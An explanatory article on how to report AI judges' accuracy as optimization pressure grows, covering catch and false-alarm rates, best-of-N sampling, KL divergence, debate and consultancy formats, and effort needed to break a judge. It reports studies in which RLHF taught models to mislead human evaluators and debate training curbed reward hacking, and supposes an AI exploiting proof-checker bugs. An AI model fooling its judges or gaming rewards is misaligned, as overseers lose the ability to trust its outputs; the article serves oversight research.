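# Reporting judge accuracy as a function of optimization pressure on deceptive answers

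## Judges, wrong answers and the effort put into making them pass

In research on AI oversight, a judge is the person or model that decides whether an AI system's answer is correct. Judges grade benchmark answers, review code, and supply the approval signal that developers use to train new models. No judge catches every wrong answer, and the share it catches depends on how those answers were produced. A model's accidental mistake may be easy to spot, but a wrong answer that someone picked out of a hundred because the judge scored it highest is usually much harder to catch. Optimization pressure is the effort spent on finding answers that a judge will accept, or on training a model to produce them. Some researchers report a judge's performance as a curve across several levels of pressure, while others report a single accuracy figure.

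### Why weaker judges check stronger models

Developers train most chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or grade a model's answers and training makes the approved kind more likely. RLHF works only as far as the graders can tell good answers from bad. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected models to reach a point where even seasoned experts could no longer do this reliably. Their contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of model-written code, but language models still found substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had inserted.

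A judge may also be weaker than the model it judges because a company training a new model can use the previous one as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind modelled this situation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by having a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge a larger one on competition-style mathematics. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Much of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor, depends on the hope that checking an answer takes less ability than producing one.

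How easily a judge can catch a wrong answer depends on the output format, the form in which the answer reaches the judge. Suppose a model is asked how much water remains in a 240-litre tank after it loses 15 litres a minute for six minutes. The model might give only "160 litres", which the judge can test only by redoing the calculation. It might give numbered steps: (1) the tank loses 15 × 6 = 80 litres; (2) 240 − 80 = 160 litres remain. The judge can then check each step and find the mistake in the first. If a second model adds the critique "step 1 is wrong, 15 × 6 is 90", the judge has only one multiplication to confirm. Researchers call it debate when a second model attacks the answer before the judge decides, and consultancy when one model argues for an answer unopposed. However, McAleese and colleagues found that critic models sometimes describe bugs that do not exist, which can lead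 a judge to reject a correct answer.

A formal proof is also an output format, and an extreme one. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every inference. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after one day, once several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

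People still have some work to do even then, because the code may prove something other than the advertised theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, since Lean counts zero as a natural number. OpenAI had released a large batch of AI-written mathematics papers the month before. Of about 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

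### Catch rate, false alarms and accuracy

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it blends the other two in proportions that depend on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Writing *w* for the share of wrong answers, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

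accuracy = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *f*)

When *w* is small, the catch rate has little effect on accuracy. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and rejects 45 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 950 correct ones. Its catch rate is 90%, its false-alarm rate 2% and its accuracy 97.6%. If someone then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge rejects only 10 of them, the catch rate falls to 20% but accuracy falls only to 94.1%. A judge that approved every answer would be 95% accurate. The change is large for anyone relying on the approved answers, because the share of them that are wrong rises from about one in 190 to about one in 24.

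In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe a real choice between two judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations with an accuracy of 85%; the other caught 57% with an accuracy of 90%. Choosing by accuracy would have meant picking the judge that missed more violations. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of good answers accepted, which does not change with the mix of good and bad answers. The first judge scores higher on this measure, at 81% against 75%. But it also rejected 64 more good responses while catching 16 more bad ones, so whether it is the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Kenton and colleagues deal with the same imbalance by using the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 calculated from the numbers of right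 and wrong answers that the judge accepted and rejected.

The judge's raw approval rate is a separate measure, and it can mislead. In the example with 1,000 answers, approval rises from 93.6% to 97.1% while the number of correct answers stays the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a raw score from an imperfect judge misstates the true share of correct answers, and that correcting it requires both of the judge's error rates. A judge that calls every response correct gives a score of 100% however many are actually correct. Judge hacking means raising approval without raising correctness, or while lowering it.

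The term "false positive" means different things in different papers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), it means a wrong answer that a person accepted, so the false positive rate is one minus the catch rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers, it means a false alarm, where a system flagged an error that was not there.

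### Natural, planted and optimized errors

Natural errors are the mistakes a model makes while trying to answer correctly. Users ordinarily meet errors of this kind, but a test needs errors that someone has already identified, so it over-represents those that are easy to find. McAleese and colleagues, for example, took their natural bugs from answers that a rater had already marked down, so a person had caught every bug before the test began.

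Planted errors avoid the labelling problem, because whoever inserts an error knows where it is. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* scored reviewing systems on 100 errors inserted into 10 papers. All the systems struggled with errors of omission, and seven of the 100 errors were not found by any system. It is unknown how well such results carry over to real papers, because the benchmark drew its errors evenly from each category and real papers may contain more of the kinds that current systems miss. The benchmark also gives no false-alarm rate, so a system that flagged everything would score very well.

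Optimized errors are wrong answers that were selected or trained to get past the judge. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. RLHF rewards whatever people approve, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that it made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators in both question answering and programming. The comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it failed wouldn't be mistaken for a change in how persuasive its wrong answers were.

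The boundary between planted and optimized errors is blurry. The contractors who inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues had access to a critic model and were told to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler for both the research team and the critics. Even this very small amount of optimization pressure changed what the test measured.

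### Ways of adding effort

The easiest way to add pressure is best-of-N sampling, in which a researcher draws N answers from a model, has the judge score them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. At N = 1 there is no pressure. The model never changes, so the researcher can plot judge accuracy against N without any training.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N as a stand-in for training. It sampled 50 solutions per question and computed the effect of smaller draws from that pool. If the judge's scores rank the answers in a pool of size *M* from 1 (lowest) to *M* (highest), the chance that the best of *n* draws with replacement is the answer ranked *r* is (*r*/*M*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*M*)^*n*. In a pool of 50, the highest-scored answer has a 2% chance of being selected at *n* = 1 and an 18% chance at *n* = 10.

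Training changes the model by using the judge's approval as the reward. Each training step makes the kinds of answer the judge approves more likely, and the number of steps indicates the pressure. Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. They never updated the judge, so any decline in its performance over the run came from changes in the answers.

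Pressure can also come from people. A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail, in this case by writing wrong answers that the judge will accept, and its effort is naturally measured in hours.

### The basic pressure curve

A short calculation shows why effort matters so much even when the judge never gets any worse. Suppose an attacker, human or machine, wants a wrong answer accepted on some question and produces N wrong drafts. Each draft passes the judge with probability *p*, and the attacker may submit any draft that passes. The judge holds out only by rejecting all of them. It rejects one draft with probability 1 − *p*, so for independent drafts:

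catch rate after N drafts = (1 − *p*)^N

With *p* = 0.1, the catch rate is 90% at N = 1, 35% at N = 10 and about 0.003% at N = 100. At N = 100 the judge still rejects nine drafts in ten, but the attacker needs only one of the hundred to pass. The catch rate falls to 50% after roughly 0.69/*p* drafts, which is about seven drafts at *p* = 0.1 and about 700 at *p* = 0.001. Making the judge a hundred times harder to fool on each draft therefore only multiplies the number of drafts needed to reach that point by about a hundred.

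Real questions differ in how easily a wrong answer passes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works through the same mathematics for a model that succeeds at a task if any of *k* attempts succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The paper averages this probability over tasks, each with its own *p*, to get the rate for a whole benchmark. The catch rate over a set of questions is likewise the average of (1 − *p*)^*N*, which can behave very differently from the curve for a single question. The four hypothetical judges below all catch 90% of wrong answers when there is only one draft.

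| How *p* varies across questions | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every question | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 | 90% | 42% | 5% |
| 0.19 on half the questions, 0.01 on the other half | 90% | 51% | 18% |
| 1 on a tenth of the questions, 0 on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. If a judge's catch rate at one draft is *c*, its catch rate at N drafts can be anywhere from *c*^N to *c*, depending on how *p* is distributed. Questions on which the judge is very hard to fool keep the average up even when N is large enough that the judge is usually fooled on the others. Measuring only at N = 1 doesn't show which row a judge belongs to.

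All this assumes independent drafts, a fixed judge and an attacker who sees the judge's verdicts. Drafts from one model tend to resemble each other, so a judge that rejects the first may well reject the next twenty for the same reason. The catch rate then falls more slowly than the formula implies. If the attacker learns from each rejection, the drafts improve and the catch rate falls faster. If the judge's owner retrains it during the attack, *p* changes. An attacker who cannot see verdicts must submit a draft without knowing whether it would pass, so the catch rate stays at 1 − *p* however many drafts exist.

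The formula describes someone deliberately trying to get a wrong answer past the judge. Ordinary best-of-N picks the answer the judge scores highest, right or wrong, and with a good enough judge, more sampling can raise the share of correct answers. The curve also doesn't measure false alarms, where the judge rejects correct answers, so a useless judge that rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate at every N.

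### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists have a stricter standard, taken from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weaker judge. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines completeness to mean that the judge accepts the prover's answer whenever it is correct, and soundness to mean that the judge rejects every incorrect answer anyone could give it. In practice, researchers test soundness only against limited optimization, and *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes both definitions to allow for this.

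In terms of the curve, soundness requires *p* = 0 on every question, and no finite test can establish that. If a judge rejects all of 1,000 independent wrong drafts on a question, *p* could still be as high as 0.3% under the usual 95% confidence bound. At that value, an attacker with another 1,000 drafts would get at least one through about 95% of the time.

The structure of some tasks guarantees a minimum chance of catching a wrong answer, which testing cannot do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that must meet J requirements. A checker who picks one requirement at random will expose a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J, however well the model argues for it. With 20 requirements, a faulty schedule has at most a 5% chance of passing 60 independent checks. AI judges have no such guarantee. Their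 developers rate them by average performance, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this can hide systematic failures that a model arguing for a wrong answer could exploit.

Proof checkers come closest to soundness, but even they are programs with bugs. Past errors in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks that until developers fix the remaining problems, a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use them to prove a false statement. Aaronson saw no sign of this happening, and as of November 2026 knew of no Lean-certified AI result that had to be retracted.

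## Four views of what a test of a judge should report

Outside formal proof, no judge is guaranteed to be accurate, so researchers have to test judges and decide what to report. Some report a single accuracy figure at a stated setting. Others plot accuracy against optimization pressure, and others report how much effort it takes to break the judge. A fourth group thinks judge accuracy is the wrong quantity, and asks instead whether honest answers earn more approval than dishonest ones, or whether the selected answers are correct.

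### One accuracy figure at a stated setting

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether a judge who cannot read a story can answer questions about it by reading arguments from models that can. For debate, they defined judge accuracy as the share of questions the judge gets right when two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers. For consultancy, they ran each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and averaged the results. In the main comparison, they used best-of-16 sampling for every debater and consultant, and capped transcripts at 900 words so that no format could gain an advantage by giving the judge more to read. The result for each format is one point on a curve of accuracy against optimization pressure, and the results can be compared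 because every format uses the same amount of sampling.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to nine tasks, four judge models and six formats. The study used 128 questions per task and took about five million model calls. Repeating it at several levels of pressure would have cost much more, and the money might have been better spent on more questions, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 128 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

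They treated judge accuracy as a proxy for how useful a format would be for training. They had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which human raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also reported results for consultants that chose their own answer, which is closer to how people use models, and one of the mathematics tasks used solutions that a model had produced naturally. Accuracy measured on naturally occurring errors describes what a user is likely to encounter. Best-of-N sampling also had little effect on accuracy in their tests, which suggests that results from one setting can sometimes represent results from many. However, Arcadia Alignment points out that a language model picked the drafts it found most persuasive, which is not the same as optimizing against the judge's own scores.

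Another argument for the single figure is that average performance is easy to estimate, because a researcher can sample a few hundred cases and take the mean. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing classifiers against deliberate attack, note that no such procedure exists for worst-case performance. They also accept that when attacks are rare and the mistakes they cause do little harm, robustness may not justify any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

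*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that a judge's accuracy after a debate means little unless researchers also know what the judge believed beforehand. In one of its settings, GPT-5.2 judged about 90% of questions correctly with debate, but it started at 85%, so the gain was only about five percentage points.

Measurements at one setting can also guide a practical decision. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes checking, before deploying a debate format, whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of only summarizing them. In its experiments on code and logic, debate helped when both conditions held. A developer could run both checks in an afternoon without plotting a curve.

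### The whole pressure curve

The practice of plotting accuracy against attack strength comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Researchers usually give the attacker a perturbation budget, such as the most that any pixel may change, and plot the share of images the classifier still gets right as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues put this plot on their checklist for anyone proposing a defence.

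Part of their reason was that the plot exposes broken attacks. A larger budget can only help the attacker, so if accuracy ever rises with the budget, something is wrong with the attack. An attacker who can change every pixel by half its full range can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can beat random guessing at that budget. If the measured curve levels off well above chance, the attack has failed. A single accuracy figure at a small budget would have hidden this failure and made the defence look strong.

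Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) gave another reason in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, after running 15 attack methods against 16 defended models. They found that which of two defences was more robust could depend on the perturbation budget or the number of attack iterations, and concluded that comparing defences at one configuration could not show that one was better. The same could happen with judges. If the accuracy curves for debate and consultancy cross beyond N = 16, a developer who relies on a comparison at best-of-16 will choose the wrong format for a training run that optimizes past the crossing.

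More recent work on classifiers makes similar arguments. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes researchers for testing attacks under incompatible success criteria and unequal computing budgets, and recommends curves as more informative than single-point estimates. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that the curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

For language models, the curve also has roots in research on over-optimized reward models, which are trained to predict human approval. Arcadia Alignment uses that work to argue that the slope of a best-of-N curve may be more informative than its height. Best-of-N is a weaker optimizer than reinforcement learning, so a curve may end at a respectable accuracy only because sampling applied too little pressure to lower it further. If reinforcement learning moves further along a similar curve, a downward slope at the end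 of the best-of-N test suggests that accuracy will keep falling during training.

The shape of the curve also matters during training. In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation over training steps, so they need a curve to detect it. They point out that developers who lack known answers cannot tell when a model's accuracy has peaked, and so cannot stop training there. A judge with modest but steady accuracy may therefore be more useful than one whose accuracy starts higher and then falls.

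Measuring a whole curve also need not take much more work than measuring its last point. Some attacks on classifiers find the smallest change that fools the model on each image. Carlini and colleagues explain that sorting the images by the size of that change gives the whole curve. Similarly, if a judge assesses up to 100 wrong drafts per question and the researcher notes which draft passed first, the researcher can calculate the catch rate at every N from 1 to 100. This helps less with human judges, because few people will read 100 drafts on the same question, and those who do will remember the earlier ones.

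Effort is not the only possible horizontal axis. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the chance of successful oversight as a function of how capable the overseer and the overseen system are. They note that US rules require a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a core-damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors, while most guarantees for chains of AI overseers have been qualitative. Their method gives each side an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, for its skill at a particular oversight game. If the overseer is rated *G* and its opponent *H*:

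chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer rated 400 Elo points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. A capability gap and optimization pressure can both make wrong answers more convincing, but they are separate variables. A developer can raise N from 10 to 1,000 with the same model, or replace the model and keep N fixed.

### The effort needed to break the judge

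Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of attack iterations or queries. In their example, the accuracy of two defences falls to zero, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. They consider the second defence more resistant, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

This way of reporting becomes more attractive if every judge fails eventually. In a blog post about the debate-training study, Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit flaws unless something in the process prevents it. If they are right, the final accuracy of a fixed judge is a poor measure of its quality, and it is more useful to report how much optimization the judge withstands before it fails. A developer could use that figure to decide how many training steps to run before having people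 inspect the results, and a company facing outside attackers could compare it with how much optimization those attackers could apply.

However, Carlini and colleagues doubt that small differences in effort protect anyone, because they see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. How much this matters for judges depends on how much money or time each draft takes. In the earlier example, the judge's catch rate falls to 50% after about 700 drafts. Those drafts would cost seven dollars if a model wrote them for a cent each, but would take a person about 175 hours at 15 minutes each.

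Reporting the effort also requires defining "broken". If it means a catch rate of 50% or below, three of the four hypothetical judges in the earlier table break after 7, 8 and 11 drafts, so they look nearly the same even though their catch rates at N = 100 are far apart. The fourth judge never breaks by that definition, but it accepts any wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, and an attacker who knows which questions those are needs only one draft.

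A test can compare judges by how much effort it takes to fool them, without setting a single threshold. Kirchner and colleagues rank their judges on a variety of attacks, and say that more comprehensive sets of attacks come closer to measuring soundness. This is less convenient than a single number, but it avoids having to decide how many training steps are equivalent to an hour of a red-teamer's time.

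### The case against measuring judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong metric for alignment purposes. They illustrate this with an imaginary format, OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly argue for the right answer when given the choice. In the paper's experiments with grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score over 90% on judge accuracy without any oversight.

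They also object to the usual baseline, in which a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In their view, the finding that debate beats this baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) themselves describe the baseline as probably weak.

Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. Let *t* be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and *u* the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing a model argue for that:

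agent score difference = log *t* − log *u*

Suppose the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying model with probability 0.6. These probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. The agent score difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. It is positive because a model is more likely to be believed when it tells the truth. If the judge had to give yes-or-no verdicts, it would believe the model both times and be right only half the time, no better than chance. OpenTrust believes both models with probability 1, so it correctly scores log 1 − log 1 = 0, since telling the truth gives a model no advantage over lying.

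Such a difference would produce more honesty in a model that responds more strongly to incentives. One option in the benchmark is to assume that a model argues for the true answer with probability *e*^(*d*/β) / (1 + *e*^(*d*/β)), where *d* is the agent score difference and a smaller β means a stronger response. With *d* = 0.29, the model would be honest 57% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 0.1. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest plotting the agent score difference against a measure of how persuasive the model is, to see whether the incentive for honesty is likely to persist as models improve.

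The objection to judge accuracy is narrower than it first appears. In simultaneous debate between identical models, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side a given model is on, so *u* = 1 − *t* and the two measures are equivalent. In practice, the benchmark replaces the logarithms with a formula based on squared errors, because a logarithm becomes infinite when the judge's belief reaches zero. The formula simplifies to 2(*t* − *u*), or 0.4 in the example. If a consultant argues for each side equally often, the judge's average belief in the right answer is (1 + *t* − *u*)/2, which always ranks formats in the same order as the benchmark's formula. The objection is therefore strongest when models choose their own side, or when researchers turn the judge's beliefs into yes-or-no verdicts.

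The logarithmic and squared versions can also rank judges differently. A judge that believes truthful models with probability 0.3 and lying models with probability 0.15 scores 0.69 on the logarithmic version, above the example's 0.29, but 0.3 on the squared version, below the example's 0.4. Both versions rely on prompting current models to argue for false answers, so the results apply to real deception only if these imitations resemble it.

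A test could also report how many of the answers that survive selection are correct. Arcadia Alignment takes this approach, arguing that a judge used in training only has to be informative on average. Suppose half of a model's drafts are correct. One judge has an 80% catch rate and a 60% false-alarm rate, so its accuracy is 60%. Another has a 60% catch rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, so its accuracy is 70%. For both judges, two thirds of the accepted answers are correct. Someone who keeps drawing drafts until one passes will therefore get equally good answers with either judge, but will need about twice as many drafts with the first.

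Kenton and colleagues focus on the trained model for a similar reason. They value the judge's verdicts as a means of producing a good model. After debate training, they keep only the model's first answer and discard the critic. They would even accept a critic that lies, as long as its attacks lead to correct first answers.

The main drawback of this measure is that it mixes the effects of the judge, the model and the optimizer. If 80% of the surviving answers are correct, the judge may be good, or the model may rarely make mistakes. The next model may make different mistakes, and one deliberately trying to get a wrong answer accepted could leave only wrong answers among the survivors.

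### Is every curve only an upper bound?

A measured pressure curve shows how well a judge does against the attacks someone tried. A better attack may exist at the same level of effort, so the measured catch rate is, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on the worst-case rate. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it means showing that no attack works. Only a proof can supply a lower bound, and for classifiers, such proofs generally cover only a specific set of inputs.

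Carlini and colleagues advise that if a defence first claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, subsequent papers should report 80%. A judge's pressure curve would need the same kind of revision. *Adversarial Frontiers* notes that because the attacks are empirical, they yield only an estimate of the ideal curve. *Evaluating the Evaluators* adds that incorrect implementations and unequal computing budgets can distort comparisons between attacks, so even the best known attack may not be the best available one.

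The usual reply is that a bound is informative when the report states how much effort went into the attack. If a judge catches only 30% of wrong answers after 100 drafts, a better attack could only lower that rate, so a developer knows enough to reject the judge for work where attackers can generate 100 drafts. A catch rate of 95% is weaker evidence, since it shows only that this attack mostly failed at this level of effort. Kirchner and colleagues accept a limit of this kind in their relaxed version of soundness. Reporting a single figure has the same problem, because a catch rate at best-of-16 is also an upper bound on robustness.

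Researchers can also tighten the bound. *Adversarial Frontiers* measures how close each attack comes to optimal, so readers can see how far to trust the estimate. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves, and counting an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it. The second recommendation can greatly lower a judge's measured catch rate. If two attacks each fool a judge on 20% of questions, with no overlap, the catch rate is 80% against either attack alone but 60% against both together.

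Comparisons between judges are harder to make reliable. Suppose one judge's measured catch rate is 70% and another's is 80%. The first judge could still have the higher true worst-case rate, especially if the researchers tailored their attack to it and reused the attack unchanged on the second. Readers can't tell this from the number of drafts, so the researchers would also have to report how much work went into designing the attack for each judge.

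### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting the judge for different purposes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish oversight as a training method, which should make honesty the best policy for a model, from oversight meant to catch a model's false statements. Someone training a model has good reason to care about incentives and whether the resulting answers are correct. Someone using a judge to block a finished model's wrong answers needs to know the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate at the level of optimization pressure those answers have been under. The same company can use judges for both purposes.

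The rest of the disagreement is about facts. If judges' accuracy barely declines as pressure grows, or declines at about the same rate for all of them, one figure at a sensible level of pressure is enough for choosing between them, but it isn't enough if the curves for different output formats cross. Reporting the effort needed to break a judge makes most sense if drafts, training steps and hours of human work can be put on a common scale, or if the defender already knows which of these the attacker will use. Developers will also usually apply more pressure than a test can, so the case for measuring a whole curve is much stronger if the measured part predicts accuracy at higher pressure.

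## Whether adversarial effort can be measured on one scale

To plot judge accuracy against optimization pressure, researchers have measured pressure in at least five ways: number of samples, KL divergence, training steps, money and hours of human work. Each is useful for comparing judges under one kind of attack. None converts reliably from one kind of attack to another, so nobody can yet say how many training steps are equivalent to 100 samples.

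### Number of samples

The N in best-of-N is easy to report, and it is useful for assessing the threat from an attacker with a limited number of attempts. However, it doesn't reflect which model generated the samples. A hundred drafts from a strong model will probably include more convincing wrong answers than a hundred from a weak one.

N also doesn't determine the pressure unless the researcher always keeps the top-scoring answer. In soft best-of-N, the researcher draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to *e*^(β × score). At β = 0 the judge's scores have no effect, however large N is, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this method to models that control robots, with N fixed at 75 and β varied from 0.5 to 16. In *Inference-Time Reward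 Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose drawing a random number of samples each time, so that the average number can take any value above one. Researchers can also adjust the pressure with quantilizers, which pick at random from a top-scoring fraction of the answers, by changing that fraction.

### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far selection or training has moved a model's answers from where they started. It is the average, over answers the optimized process gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL applies to both selection and training, which helped make it the standard axis in research on reward models.

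For best-of-N, researchers have long used a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive it, let *u* be the share of the model's answers that the judge scores below a given answer. *u* is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density N*u*^(N − 1) for the best of N draws. KL is the average logarithm of that density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log *u*. That average is −1/N, which gives the formula.

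| N | KL from the formula (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. In its example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-N can at most make the model always give the answer the judge prefers, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

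The formula is accurate when the model rarely repeats itself. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. When δ is one in a million, this bound is about 0.0002 nats at N = 10 but about 2 nats at N = 1,000. A model asked for a bare number may produce only a few different answers in 100 attempts, while its worked solutions will nearly all differ in wording. In that case, the same N shifts the model's output distribution by different amounts in the two formats.

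KL also doesn't measure what the optimization is aimed at. Picking the longest of 16 answers produces a KL of up to 1.84 nats, and so does picking the one the judge scores highest, but only the second optimizes against the judge.

Other measures of distance would give the curve a different shape. The last column of the table shows χ² divergence, which squares the ratio of each answer's new likelihood to its original likelihood, averages the result under the original model, and subtracts one. For best-of-N with no repeated answers, it equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), so it grows roughly in proportion to N, while KL grows with the logarithm of N. A catch rate that falls in a straight line against KL would therefore drop sharply and then flatten when plotted against χ². *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that limiting χ² often prevented reward hacking better than limiting KL, because χ² penalizes answers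 far from the original model's more heavily. If so, χ² may also be the better warning sign, but researchers have plotted results against it much less often.

### A whole curve from one pool

One pool of *M* scored answers is enough to calculate a whole best-of-*n* curve. The earlier formula, which assumes draws with replacement, gives the chance of selecting the answer of rank *r*, counted from the worst:

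(*r*/*M*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*M*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below *r*, so that the answer was never drawn. Beirami and colleagues prove the same rule for a model's full range of answers, and the pool version treats the pool as if it were the model.

Suppose a pool has five answers, and the judge gives its highest score to a wrong one.

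| Rank | Answer | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 5 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest score) | wrong | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | wrong | 20% | 12% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | correct | 20% | 20% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 4 | correct | 20% | 28% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 (highest score) | wrong | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| Chance of selecting a correct answer | | 40% | 48% | 32% | 11% |

Selection helps at first because it removes the two answers the judge rightly dislikes, but further selection hurts because it concentrates on the answer the judge is most wrong about.

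The same weights give a catch rate if the pool contains only wrong answers. If the judge rejects the lowest *k* of *M* answers, the weights of those *k* answers sum to (*k*/*M*)^*n*. This is the earlier formula (1 − *p*)^N, with *p* estimated as the share of the pool that the judge accepts.

The estimate gets less reliable as *n* approaches the size of the pool. In a pool of 50, the top answer has 64% of the weight at *n* = 50, so the result depends mostly on whether that answer is correct. Arcadia Alignment mostly stops at best-of-10 for this reason. Other researchers average over every subset of *n* different answers from the pool, which avoids drawing the same answer twice. In the pool of five, this gives 50% instead of 48% at *n* = 2, but 0% instead of 32% at *n* = 5, because the only subset of five is the whole pool, and its top-scoring answer is wrong. A report should state which method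 it used, although the difference is small when the pool is much larger than *n*.

Both versions also need a judge with finely graded scores. A judge whose score is the share of eight votes, as in the debate-training study, can give only nine different scores, so many answers will tie for first place. Arcadia Alignment avoided ties by using judges that give a one-word verdict and taking the probability the model assigned to that word as the score. This made the test less realistic, because developers would more likely train against a judge that reasons before deciding.

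### Steps, money and hours

Training steps are easy to count, but how much each one changes the model depends on the settings. In their debate-training study, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for the run without a critic, and only about half of each debate batch trained the model to write answers. A hundred steps of debate training therefore put less pressure on the judge than a hundred steps without debate. If a debate judge stays accurate for more steps than an unassisted one, part of the difference may come from this lower pressure. The lower pressure is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the judge's performance also differed between the two runs by the time accuracy peaked.

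The effect of a training step can also change within a run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), some models improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then began gaining approval much faster. A test that ended at step 500 would have missed the change.

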